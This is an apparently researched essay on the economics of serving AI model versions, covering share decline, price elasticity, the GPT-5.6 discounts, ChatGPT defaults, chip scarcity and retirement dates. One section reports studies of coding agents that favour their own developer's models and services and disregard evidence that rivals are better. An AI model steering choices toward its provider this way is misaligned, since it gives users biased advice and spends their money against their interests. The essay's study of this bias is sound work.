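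| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 0.5 |

Each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.4 or 0.5, so the ranking of the uses in the middle is uncertain. Programming and trivia do stand apart, and they differ in the expected direction. Across all twelve uses, the formula θ(1 − s)g predicted the rate of decline well on average, and it also did so for versions that entered after the period used to estimate the coefficients.

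Translation is the clear exception. The formula predicts a half-life of about five months, but frontier versions' average share of translation tokens rose from 1.6% one to two months after entry to 3.0% after about a year, and they were still gaining customers late in their first year. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens but only 0.2% of programming tokens. Hosts could therefore keep serving an old version, mainly for translators, longer than a more capable one that programmers have stopped using.

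Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in the 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, also find that no single model dominates across uses and that the leading models change often. According to the working paper, the ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of the traffic that month and about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. In programming, Claude 3.5 lost the lead to 3.7, then 4, then 4.5, each right after its release, and xAI's fast and cheap Grok Code Fast 1 later took the lead. Customers in marketing and trivia had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite model.

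Most traffic goes to models less capable than the best one on sale. In December 2025, 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best available model scored above 0.7. The capability coefficient θ can still be large, because it compares versions at the same price, and the best models usually cost more. Even so, the average served copy will be less capable than the best one for as long as many customers have tasks that a cheaper model does well enough.

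### Inside applications

A model could lose share without any customer replacing it. If a role-play app that uses an old model stays the same size while a coding app that uses a new one grows tenfold, the old model's share falls even though no customer has judged it worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with archived pages for 277 applications, which show each one's ten most-used models. They found that frontier versions lost about 5.4% of their share inside an application each week, compared with 7.1% on the whole platform. The true figure inside applications is probably higher, since the pages stop listing a version when it drops out of the top ten. The total decline over the first half-year does reflect customers changing models. In their breakdown, changes within applications accounted for 116% of it and changes in the applications' sizes for −16%, because the applications that relied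 on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest.

A new frontier version typically entered an application's top ten models one week after it appeared on OpenRouter, and its share of that application's usage peaked after about four weeks. Coding applications replaced versions fastest, while role-play and creative-writing applications were among the slowest.

The number of models a customer uses at one time is less clear. Using anonymised account records from OpenRouter, Borri and colleagues found that the average account uses more than five models and that 70% of accounts use models from at least two providers. Fradkin also found that using several models was common in the apps he examined, including the coding assistants Cline and Roo Code. But Demirer and colleagues found that slightly more than half of the firms using Microsoft's cloud in mid-2025 used only one model in a given month.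 Most of the others sent more than 90% of their usage to a single model, which suggests that they were only trying out the rest.

The two groups of customers are very different. People come to OpenRouter for a choice of models, while Microsoft's service mainly offered OpenAI's at the time. The counts may also measure different things. Borri and colleagues treat each version as a separate model and their records cover 28 months, whereas the Microsoft figures are monthly. If the average of five covers an account's whole history, a customer who used one version at a time and upgraded every few months would easily reach it. Cline is a tool in which thousands of programmers each choose a model, so it can use many models even if each programmer uses only one.

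The number of copies served depends more on how customers divide their traffic among models than on how many models they have tried. A firm that sends 95% of its requests to one version and 5% to four others supports copies of essentially one version, and when it replaces that version, nearly all of its demand moves at once. A firm that divides its requests evenly among five versions moves only a fifth of its demand when it replaces one of them. Aubakirova and colleagues find that some early users of a model stay with it far longer than later users do, apparently because it was the first to do what they needed. Such customers may sustain a small amount of demand for an old version for a long time.

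### Share and count

A frontier version that has lost more than 90% of its share may still be processing about as many tokens as before. For the 28 frontier versions still on sale a year after entry, the median loss of token share between the fourth and fifty-second weeks was 91%. Over the same period, total paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold. The median version's revenue fell only 8%, and since list prices rarely change, its traffic probably stayed about the same.

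If copies followed this traffic exactly, a version that started the year with 100 of the 1,000 copies serving OpenRouter's customers would have 92 of about 12,000 a year later. Its share would have fallen from 10% to less than 1%, but the hosts would have removed only eight of its copies while adding about 11,000 copies of other versions. Selection in this market therefore works mainly through which copies operators add. In practice, the old version would probably need fewer than 92 copies, because operators keep finding ways to get more tokens out of each chip.

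OpenRouter has grown unusually fast, partly by attracting customers who might otherwise have bought directly from developers. In the wider market, older versions probably lose copies in absolute terms as well. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if OpenRouter's revenue had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the median version's revenue would have fallen by between 67% and 78% in its first year. The result also depends on which versions count as frontier. When the frontier is defined as the top tenth of each week's new releases instead of the top tenth of everything on sale, the median version's revenue on OpenRouter fell by 39%. These figures all exclude versions that developers withdrew within the year, whose traffic fell to zero.

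If the market grows twelvefold in a year, a model version can lose nine tenths of its share and keep all of its copies. If the market only doubles, the same loss of share leaves the version with a fifth of its traffic, and a busy version will lose about four fifths of its copies. The capability coefficient could be the same in both cases, because it determines how customers divide their traffic among versions, not the total amount of traffic.

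## Price changes: how much cheaper tokens raise a model's usage

A model version can gain traffic without being any better than its rivals if it costs less. *Price elasticity* is the percentage change in usage for a one percent change in price. For large changes, economists usually calculate it from logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new usage / old usage) / ln(new price / old price)

The price elasticity of demand is normally negative, because usage rises when the price falls. At −0.5, a 10% price cut raises usage by about 5%, so revenue falls. At −1, usage rises just enough to keep revenue the same, and when elasticity is more negative than −1, a price cut increases revenue.

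### Why expensive models can look popular

The simplest way to estimate elasticity is to plot the usage of many models against their prices. Aubakirova and colleagues did this with OpenRouter's records and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about −0.06.

That estimate probably understates buyers' sensitivity to price by a lot, because better models cost more. Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on a 100-point capability index was associated with a price about 4% higher. Suppose the true elasticity is −1 and model A costs twice as much as model B but is half a standard deviation more capable. A's higher price halves its usage relative to B's, but with a capability coefficient of 2.74, its higher quality multiplies its usage by about four. A therefore gets twice as much traffic as B, and someone who compared only their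 prices and usage would conclude that buyers prefer high prices.

### Estimates that try to hold quality constant

Zhang and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of about −0.7 for the median version, using the same regression that gave the capability coefficient. The regression still compares expensive versions with cheap ones, so if the expensive ones have advantages that the benchmarks miss, such as reliability, buyers will look less sensitive to price than they are.

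The usual remedy is an *instrument*, something that affects how much of a product people buy only by changing its price. Zhang and colleagues tried two. The first was DeepSeek's arrival in January 2025 with prices about a tenth of its competitors'. List prices barely moved in response, so the instrument mostly picked out the versions that were already expensive. Measuring how buyers respond to price would have required sharp price cuts on those versions. They also applied the same method to 26 different eight-week periods, and the result for the DeepSeek period was typical.

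The second instrument was the lowest price independent hosts charged for other developers' models of similar size. This price should follow the cost of hardware. It helped explain why one version cost more than another, but not when a version's price changed. Neither instrument isolates the effect of price, and Zhang and colleagues describe their −0.7 as a comparison across versions.

They also looked at 23 cases in which developers changed their own list prices for closed-weight versions by at least 10%. The implied elasticity was about −0.06 after one week, −0.63 after eight weeks and −0.89 after twelve. Allowing for slow switching, they estimate the full response at −0.87, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to −1.49. The weights stayed the same when the prices changed, but there were few price changes, and the versions' shares had already been moving in the month before each change.

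Developers' prices suggest that usage responds more strongly to price than an elasticity of −0.7 implies. At that elasticity, a developer could raise its price, serve fewer tokens and collect more revenue, so a company that maximises profit would charge more. For open-weight models that both the developer and independent hosts sell, the developer's median price is about 3.7 times the cheapest host's. If that host charges roughly what serving costs, the developer's margin is 73%, which would maximise profit at an elasticity of about −1.4. But developers may keep prices low to win customers for later models, in which case the margin is weaker evidence of elasticity.

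List prices change so rarely that Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, gave up on estimating demand for single models. Only 0.02% of the variation in price came from changes in individual models' prices over time. Lisk instead grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, and estimated an average elasticity of −0.78. A group's average price can fall just because customers move to a cheaper model within it. The estimate also assumes that the whole market, including potential purchases outside the data, is twice the observed usage. If the market is 1.5 times the observed usage, the elasticity is −1.10.

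Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model, which removes most differences in quality. The price elasticity of usage was −1.08 in this comparison and −1.11 in their preferred version, which also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts. Without adjusting for which model each host served, it was −0.55. Part of the response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheaper hosts when customers let it choose.

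The table shows what each estimate would mean for a version that halved its price.

| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity | Traffic | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, with no adjustment for quality | −0.06 | +4% | −48% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different versions, adjusted for capability | −0.7 | +62% | −19% |
| Lisk | Groups of one company's models | −0.78 | +72% | −14% |
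| Zhang and colleagues | The same version before and after a price change | −0.87 | +83% | −9% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | −1.11 | +116% | +8% |

The last estimate controls for quality best, but it is the least useful for predicting which weight files gain copies. When a host cuts its price and takes customers from another host of the same model, copies move from one company to the other, and the total number of copies may not change. An elasticity between −0.7 and −1.5 seems most plausible to me for competition between versions.

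### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut some prices by far more than usual. It had launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July in three sizes, from most to least capable: Sol, Terra and Luna. The programmer Simon Willison recorded prices per million tokens of $5 for input and $30 for output for Sol, $2.50 and $15 for Terra, and $1 and $6 for Luna.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that Terra and Luna went on sale at half price through OpenRouter on 27 July. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its list prices three days later, by about 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Together, the two cuts made Luna 90% cheaper than at launch and Terra 60% cheaper. The half-price offer ended on 14 August, after 19 days, but the list-price cuts remained.

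During the offer, Luna processed 13.8 times as many tokens a day as before, and Terra 5.6 times as many. Sol, whose price had not changed, processed 1.11 times as many. Dividing Luna's and Terra's growth by Sol's gives price elasticities of about −1.1 for Luna and −1.8 for Terra. Both would be slightly larger in magnitude if the calculation allowed for the first three days, when the discount was only 50%. At the discounted prices, customers' spending rose by about 40% on Luna and more than doubled on Terra.

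Sol is a useful control because the same company released it on the same day. Its usage also jumped when it got a 50% discount on OpenRouter on 17 August, so the first jump was probably not a coincidence. OpenAI then lowered Sol's list price to $4 and $20 until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

The exact elasticities are much less certain. Terra and Luna were less than three weeks old when the offer began and together had only 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens, so customers may still have been discovering them. A sale also attracts attention, and customers can save up work for it.

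Traffic after the offer is harder to explain by price. The prices of Terra and Luna on OpenRouter doubled overnight, which at an elasticity of −1 should have halved their traffic. Instead, their average daily traffic over the next six days was 1.38 times the average during the offer. Only about 32% of the 100,000 or more customers who had used the models during the offer used them again in those six days. In a thread on X, OpenRouter (2026) said the higher volume was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. Some of these customers may have tested the models during the offer and moved their main work over afterwards, when Luna still cost 80% less than at launch.

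Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose 7.1 percentage points to 7.8%. Other companies' models lost 5.3 points and other OpenAI models, including Sol, lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from competitors. But as with the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, competitors could lose share without losing traffic. Apart from Anthropic's, the main competitors' token counts generally rose during the offer.

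The two models that gained so much traffic were less capable than Sol, whose traffic barely grew. So within the GPT-5.6 family, users favoured low prices over capability during the offer.

### Why price matters most at launch

Price cuts on this scale are rare. In Zhang and colleagues' panel, list prices changed in only 3.5% of version-weeks, and when the price of a widely used version changed, it was as likely to rise as to fall. Demirer and colleagues found that in an average week, price changes affected 0.9% of closed-weight usage but 10.5% of open-weight usage, since many hosts compete to serve the same open-weight models.

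Even so, capability has become cheaper quickly. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a *quality-adjusted price index*, which estimates what a token would cost each week from a model of fixed capability, speed and other features. The index fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. At that rate, capability that costs $10 per million tokens would cost $2.90 a year later and $0.84 after two years. OpenAI claimed an even steeper fall after it cut Luna's price. It said that Luna performed about as well as leading models from a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task (iClarified, 2026).

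Nearly all of this decline comes from new versions. An index that follows the same versions from week to week fell by only 14% a year, and it rose by about 11% a year when Zhang and colleagues weighted versions by usage. The weighted index rose mainly because two popular models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, started at promotional prices and later became more than three times as expensive. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because many of them used cheaper technology to buy more capability instead of saving money.

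An older version therefore usually loses customers to cheaper new models while its price stays the same. A new model with the same capability and a 71% lower price would get about 2.3 times the older version's share with a price coefficient of 0.69, or about 10 times with a coefficient of 1.87, which is near the top of the range that Zhang and colleagues consider. The leading models improve by roughly one standard deviation a year, which multiplies share by about 15 if the price stays constant. On these figures, a developer would have more copies served if it used a year's progress to improve answers rather than to lower prices, though the difference is small if the higher price coefficient is right.

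The launch price also matters more than later changes because customers switch slowly. Everyone who adopts a version at launch considers its price, but a price cut six months later affects only customers who are reconsidering their choice. For the same reason, a developer can attract customers with a low launch price, raise it later and keep many of them for a while.

Free versions accounted for about 1% of the tokens that Zhang and colleagues could match to benchmarked models in the second half of 2024, 33% in the first half of 2025 and 9% in 2026. Some of this was testing before a release, as when OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 free on OpenRouter under the name "Optimus Alpha". The elasticity formula does not work for a price of zero, because zero has no logarithm. Operators limit how much free traffic each customer can send, so the number of copies serving it depends on how much the operator is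 willing to spend as well as on demand.

### From a lower price to more copies

Suppose an operator halves the price of a busy version with 100 served copies, and the elasticity is −0.7. Traffic rises by 62%, so if peak traffic rises in proportion, the operator needs 162 copies. Total revenue falls by 19%, and revenue per copy halves.

Whether the operator wants to do this depends on the cost of the extra copies. At a 73% margin, every $100 of revenue before the cut covers $27 of serving costs and leaves $73. After the cut, revenue is $81 and serving costs are $44, which leaves $37. The cut would increase profit only if traffic more than tripled, which requires an elasticity beyond about −1.7. An operator might still cut the price if it had idle chips that cost little to use, or if it wanted customers who would later buy other models.

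The operator might also cut the price because serving has become cheaper. OpenAI gave this reason in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had used Sol to find calculations its chips could skip or do in advance. If such improvements let each copy handle twice as many tokens and the operator halves the price to match, traffic still rises by 62%, but the operator needs 81 copies instead of 100.

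When price falls in step with the cost of serving, copies increase only if the elasticity is greater than one in magnitude. This is the condition for the *Jevons paradox*, named after William Stanley Jevons, an economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Demirer and colleagues doubt that AI as a whole meets the condition in the short run, because an elasticity just above one between hosts implies a smaller one for the whole market. A single version can meet it more easily because it can also take customers from other versions.

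A price cut adds no copies if the existing ones have room for the extra requests, as a little-used version's single copy often does. If no chips are available, the operator has little reason to cut the price. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes the head of Nvidia as saying that cloud GPUs were sold out in 2026, and notes that launch prices for leading models were rising. With an elasticity of −0.7, doubling the price would reduce traffic by 38% and raise revenue by 23%, so an operator short of chips could earn more from fewer copies.

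OpenRouter also carries only part of a model's traffic. Borri and colleagues estimate that it carries about 2% of all AI traffic. If it carried the same share of Luna's traffic before the discount, a 13.8-fold rise on OpenRouter would have increased Luna's total traffic by only about 26%.

Finally, a small model usually needs less hardware per token, because chips have fewer weights to read and fewer calculations to do, and can often handle larger batches. At launch, Luna's tokens cost a fifth as much as Sol's. Suppose they also needed a fifth of the hardware, and that a copy of Sol took up 20 chips while a copy of Luna took up two. These are guesses, since prices include a profit margin and OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes. If a customer whose traffic kept one copy of Sol busy switched to Luna, they would need two copies, on a total of four chips. The number of served copies would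 double, while the number of chips would fall by 80%.

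## Company disclosures and buyer surveys: defaults, contracts, routing and scarce chips

The summer discounts brought GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna at least 100,000 customers on OpenRouter. A few months later, OpenAI made Luna the default for ChatGPT's free plan and for Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to its October 2026 help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. People on these plans cannot switch to the more capable Sol, and nobody can select Luna or Terra by name in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. The two plans had hundreds of millions of users at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI's decision probably affects the number of copies of Luna more than anything OpenRouter's customers do.

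### Defaults

Paying ChatGPT users have more choice, but they also start from a default. The model menu used to have an entry called "Latest". When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model, while people who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed with Sol. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports a similar change the previous spring. On 5 May, OpenAI began making GPT-5.5 Instant the default for all ChatGPT users, but paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months.

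In a rollout like this, the operator has to load the new version onto enough chips before it moves users over, so it decides how many copies to serve before most users have tried the new version.

Few people seem to change a default, judging by one disclosed figure. Until August 2025, free ChatGPT users had to ask for a reasoning model themselves, and such models made up less than 1% of their use. After OpenAI's software began choosing for them, the share rose to 7% within four months, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025).

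If 99% of users stay with the default, it has 99 times as many users as the alternative. On OpenRouter, where the capability coefficient is about 2.74, a version would have to be 1.7 standard deviations more capable than an equally priced rival to match that lead. The best models take more than a year and a half to improve by that much. But the comparison probably overstates the power of defaults, because reasoning models are slow and some free users would have turned one down even if the app had offered them the choice.

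A default moves the choice of version from users to the developer, but performance still matters. A developer that made a bad version its default would eventually lose users to other apps, though more slowly than on OpenRouter, and they would leave the whole app rather than one weight file. The developer also cares about things users don't see, such as serving cost. OpenAI describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest GPT-5.6 model to use, and people on the free plan pay nothing, so low serving cost probably explains most of Luna's new copies.

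### Routing between models

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a *router*, software that estimated how hard each request was and sent it to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router raised free users' use of reasoning models.

Fortune (2025) reported that after the launch OpenAI had to fix faulty routing, raise usage limits and bring back GPT-4o for paying users. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told the magazine that the router probably sometimes sent parts of the same query to different models, though he could not confirm this. If he is right, users who liked or disliked an answer could not have known which weight file produced it, so selection for performance would depend on OpenAI's own measurements.

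A small change in routing can have a large effect on the number of copies. Suppose that 7% refers to requests and that a reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens per reply as the fast one (an invented figure). When reasoning models get 1% of requests, they write about 9% of all tokens. At 7%, they write 43%, and total tokens rise by half, even though the number of requests stays the same.

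On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router that automatically switched free and Go users between models. They then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they asked for a reasoning model, while Plus and Pro users kept the router. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* gives another reason: the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because people preferred quick answers to better ones. Either reason would lead OpenAI to choose the cheaper, faster model, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

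If the second explanation is right, users influenced which weights OpenAI copied, even though they didn't compare versions or know that a router existed. They used ChatGPT less, and OpenAI noticed the drop and moved traffic back to the fast model. Users selected for speed, so a benchmark of answer quality would have wrongly predicted more copies of the slower model.

By October 2026, ChatGPT relied less on switching between weight files. In GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol handles every level of effort from "Instant" to "Extra High", and only the "Pro" level uses a different model. Free users who press "Think" still get Luna, but Luna works on the question for longer. A harder question then adds traffic to the same version instead of moving it to another. This matters for counting copies because a developer that replaces two models with one adjustable model will serve fewer versions even if its customers'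 preferences stay the same.

### Contracts and company purchasing

There is less public information about companies that buy under contract than announcements provide about ChatGPT. Demirer and colleagues describe many surveys on whether firms adopt AI, including official ones by Eurostat, but fewer on which models firms want. The three they cite of the second kind all come from businesses with an interest in the results: Kong, which sells software for managing connections between programs, and the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, estimates that companies' spending on direct access to models more than doubled in the first half of 2025, reaching $8.4 billion after starting the year at $3.5 billion.

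Usage records from Microsoft's cloud don't depend on respondents with a stake in the answers, but they show only what firms did, not why. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month doubled in the two years to mid-2025, though most still relied on one. Microsoft's customers, like OpenRouter's, did most of their work with models well below the best available.

A firm's choice is limited to the models its supplier offers. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed-weight models had a single host, usually the developer. Another 30 had two hosts, and most of these were OpenAI models that Microsoft also sold. Amazon and Google sold Anthropic's models, but Microsoft didn't until after the period the records cover. So in mid-2025, a bank that bought AI through Microsoft could move from one OpenAI version to the next fairly easily but needed another supplier for Claude. New versions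 often cost about the same as the ones they replaced, so upgrading probably didn't require a larger budget.

Contracts like these weaken the effect of a model's performance on its number of copies much more when buyers choose between developers than when they choose between one developer's versions. If a rival releases a model that is half a standard deviation better, the bank may wait until its contract ends to switch, and by then its own supplier may have caught up.

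Administrators of ChatGPT's business and enterprise plans can also hold back a new version, because they control which models employees can use. OpenAI requires the owners of enterprise and university workspaces to switch on GPT-6.1 Sol before anyone there can use it in Codex, its coding tool. Consumers get the new version unless they object, so consumers and employees with the same preferences could produce very different traffic in the month after a release.

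### Agents that choose which model to call

AI agents increasingly make purchasing decisions too. When a coding agent adds a summarising feature to an app, for example, it has to choose which company's model the app will call.

In a test described in Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, researchers gave two coding agents 25 Python programs, each missing a function that needed an AI model. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. Nothing in the programs favoured either company, and each agent attempted every task five times. Claude Code chose Anthropic's models more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time.

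The researchers then told each agent that the other company's service was faster and better documented, and supported the claim with invented benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic, but Claude Code stayed with Anthropic in 88% of runs.

Claude Code is a program that adds its own instructions to whatever the user asks. When the researchers sent the same tasks to Opus 4.6 without this program, the model chose Anthropic only 22% of the time, and 16% when told that OpenAI was better. The weights were identical, so the preference must have come from the instructions or other features of the program, which in effect makes it another default set by the developer. In one run, the model's written reasoning included a built-in guide to Anthropic's services as a reason for ignoring the benchmark figures.

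Some other models favour their own developer's models even without its software. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models from seven developers multi-step tasks and let each model hand parts of a task to any of the other ten. If a developer had two of the 11 models, chance alone would send 10% of each one's calls to the other. Several models called their own developer's models 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as expected by chance. Anthropic's models showed no preference, which fits with the 22% that Free Systems found, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro called other Google models less often than expected by chance.

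The agents in this test were also poor at judging the models' capability. Gao and colleagues used earlier tasks to rank the models on each skill, then checked how often an agent picked the top-ranked model.

| What the agent knew about the other models | Calls that went to the best model for the skill |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| A written profile based on public sources, in its instructions | 7.5% |
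| Test results, in its instructions | 20.8% |
| Test results that it could look up during the task | 29.5% |

Choosing at random would give about 10%. Some rankings were based on as few as 11 attempts by a model, so the agents may have chosen better than the figures suggest. Even so, if agents like these made most purchasing decisions, usage would follow capability much less closely than it does among OpenRouter's customers.

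Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of purchases in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* They asked models to write code for 20 kinds of online service, such as storage, translation and messaging, and recorded whose service the code used. Only one of the 20 was a hosted language model, and they tested no Anthropic models. To account for each service's general popularity, they subtracted the rate at which models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI chose it, because those companies sell no competing services in the test.

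Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than these controls did when it wrote a single piece of code, and 39.2 points more often when it worked as an agent on a ten-file project. Six of the seven affiliated models that Catal and colleagues tested in both settings showed a significantly stronger preference as agents.

An early choice also tended to carry over to unrelated parts of the project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google for the first file, it chose Google 90.3% of the time in four later files where another company would have worked just as well. Those files included tasks such as summarising text, which usually needs a language model. An agent that picks Google's messaging service may therefore also send traffic to Google's models.

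So far, agents delegate to each other too rarely for models that favour themselves to bring the market much closer to the one Ely and Szentes feared, in which machines build more machines like themselves. In DecisionBench, agents that knew only the other models' names made between 0.02 and 0.41 calls per task, depending on the kind of task. Even if every call went to the same version and led to 0.41 more, a hundred tasks would produce only about 69 extra calls in total (41, then 17, then 7, and so on). Code is a stronger route to such a market, because a coding agent can spend one afternoon building an app that sends requests to the same company for years.

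### Scarce chips

A model's operator can serve more copies only if it has the chips, regardless of who chooses the model. In July 2026, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, said the company was still short of supply. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, expected demand to exceed his company's capacity in both 2026 and 2027.

Capacity is nevertheless growing very fast. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how much agent work the world's AI chips could do if they were all serving models. By this estimate, capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from newer chips.

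Demand has probably grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes that both Google's token count and estimates of the world total had been growing about tenfold a year. It also calculates that if all of Nvidia's newest chips had run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, at the end of 2025, they could have generated 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Epoch AI puts demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so there may be plenty of capacity for short chats but too little for agents that read long documents.

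If demand at current prices grew tenfold in a year while capacity grew 4.6-fold, customers would want 2.2 times as many tokens as operators could supply. At a price elasticity of −0.7, the price per token would have to triple to close this gap. The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell, which suggests that operators closed most of the gap in other ways. Token counts don't show the shift towards smaller models, which need less hardware per token. Epoch AI expects this shift to continue, with the best models becoming more expensive and everyday users moving to cheaper ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fits that forecast. It launched in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Claude Opus 5, but a model that is more expensive to run would have a higher price even without a shortage.

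Usage limits also turn demand away, and they can send it to a different version. ChatGPT subscribers who pay $200 a month have a weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro, and ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 when they reach it. Very heavy demand for the newest model therefore creates traffic for an older one, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep copies of the older model in memory. Limits also protect OpenAI from subscribers who use far more than they pay for, so it might keep the limits even if it had spare chips.

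When every chip is busy, an operator can add a copy of one version only by removing a copy of another or by taking chips from research. The choice then depends on revenue per chip as well as traffic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large model earns $30 per million tokens and generates 200 tokens a second on each chip, while a small one earns $6 and generates 1,500. The large model then brings in about $22 per chip-hour and the small one about $32. The operator gives the next chip to the small model, even if customers are queuing for the large one, unless it can raise the large model's price by half. A shortage therefore weakens the link between demand and the total number of copies, but the operator still divides that total among versions, favoring those that earn the most per chip.

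Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100s at the end of 2025. During that year, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and half to serve its products. If the split was still even in December and the chips were interchangeable, stopping all research and training could at most have doubled the number of copies OpenAI served. Its later models would then have been weaker, which is one reason a developer may serve fewer copies of a current model than customers would pay for.

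Researchers also use served copies. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures this use by what it would cost an outside customer. A growing share of the demand for copies at OpenAI therefore comes from its own staff, and this staff use does not appear in marketplace records or customer surveys.

Over a longer period, a company whose models sell well can get more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's extra capacity came from a competitor, SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and rents out part of its data centres to customers that include Anthropic and Google. Anthropic may use some of those chips for training, but any that it uses for serving now hold copies of Claude.

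## Retirement records: when and why a version stops being served

An operator that is short of chips can free some by retiring older versions. *Model deprecations*, the web page where Anthropic announces retirements, says the company retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Developers publish the exact dates, so outsiders know more about when a version stops being served than about how many copies ran before then. It is harder to find out why a developer picks a particular date.

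### From notice to shutdown

A developer first *deprecates* a version, which means announcing a shutdown date and recommending a replacement. The version stays available until that date so that customers can test the replacement on their own work. After that, every request that names the old version fails.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding. Previews may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises 60 days. It gave about six months' notice twice in the first half of 2025, but every notice it has issued in 2026 has been 60 to 62 days. Some operators close a version to new customers before retiring it. Microsoft does this on its cloud 12 months after a model's launch.

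One service can stop offering a version while another continues. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will stop serving GPT-5 through its API, the interface that other companies' programs use. Microsoft (2026) gives 5 February 2027 as the date for the same version on its cloud. Resellers can also remove a version much earlier than its developer does. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists Claude Opus 5 for removal on 30 November 2026, about four months after its release, although Anthropic doesn't plan to retire it before July 2027.

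A developer can shut down a model without deleting its stored weights. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which it could do only if it had kept the weights. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* calls retired models "permanently deactivated", but this describes what customers can access, and the weights could still be in storage. A developer with the necessary chips can reload stored weights within hours. If it has deleted every copy, it would have to train the model again, and the result would not be identical.

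### How long versions last

Zhang and colleagues collected the retirement schedules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral, which together cover 141 dated versions of text models. Many of these versions were still being served in November 2026, and an average lifespan based only on retired versions would leave them out. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each month of age, it calculates the fraction of versions served at the start of the month that were still served at the end, then multiplies these fractions together. A version that is eight months old and still served counts in the first eight fractions but not in later ones.

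The median service life is 16 months. It is 18 months at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic, 11 at Mistral and 10 at Google. Google's figure is the least reliable, because its schedule no longer lists models retired before November 2025. The missing models include the Gemini 1.5 family. Google had earlier scheduled two versions in that family to retire exactly a year after release, so adding them would probably raise Google's median.

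*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) reports a separate count by Siddiqui, which found a median life of 16.4 months across 22 retirements at three providers. The two counts probably include many of the same retirements, so Siddiqui's adds only a little support.

Service lives may be getting shorter. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers in which they fell from 18–24 months to 6–12. Anthropic's dates show a smaller drop. Measured from the dates in their names, Claude versions from 2024 lasted 12 to 25 months. Those from 2025 have lasted or will last 12 to 15 months, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is still in service.

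By the time a version retires, it has lost nearly all of its market share. Developers issue the final notice a median of 11 months after release, when a version has 2.5% of its peak share on OpenRouter and has already earned 88% of the revenue it will ever earn there. The median retired version stayed in service for eight months after its share fell below a tenth of the peak. At shutdown it had about 1% of its peak share, but in a market that had grown twelvefold since the peak, that would still be 12% of its peak traffic.

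### Whether lost demand sets the date

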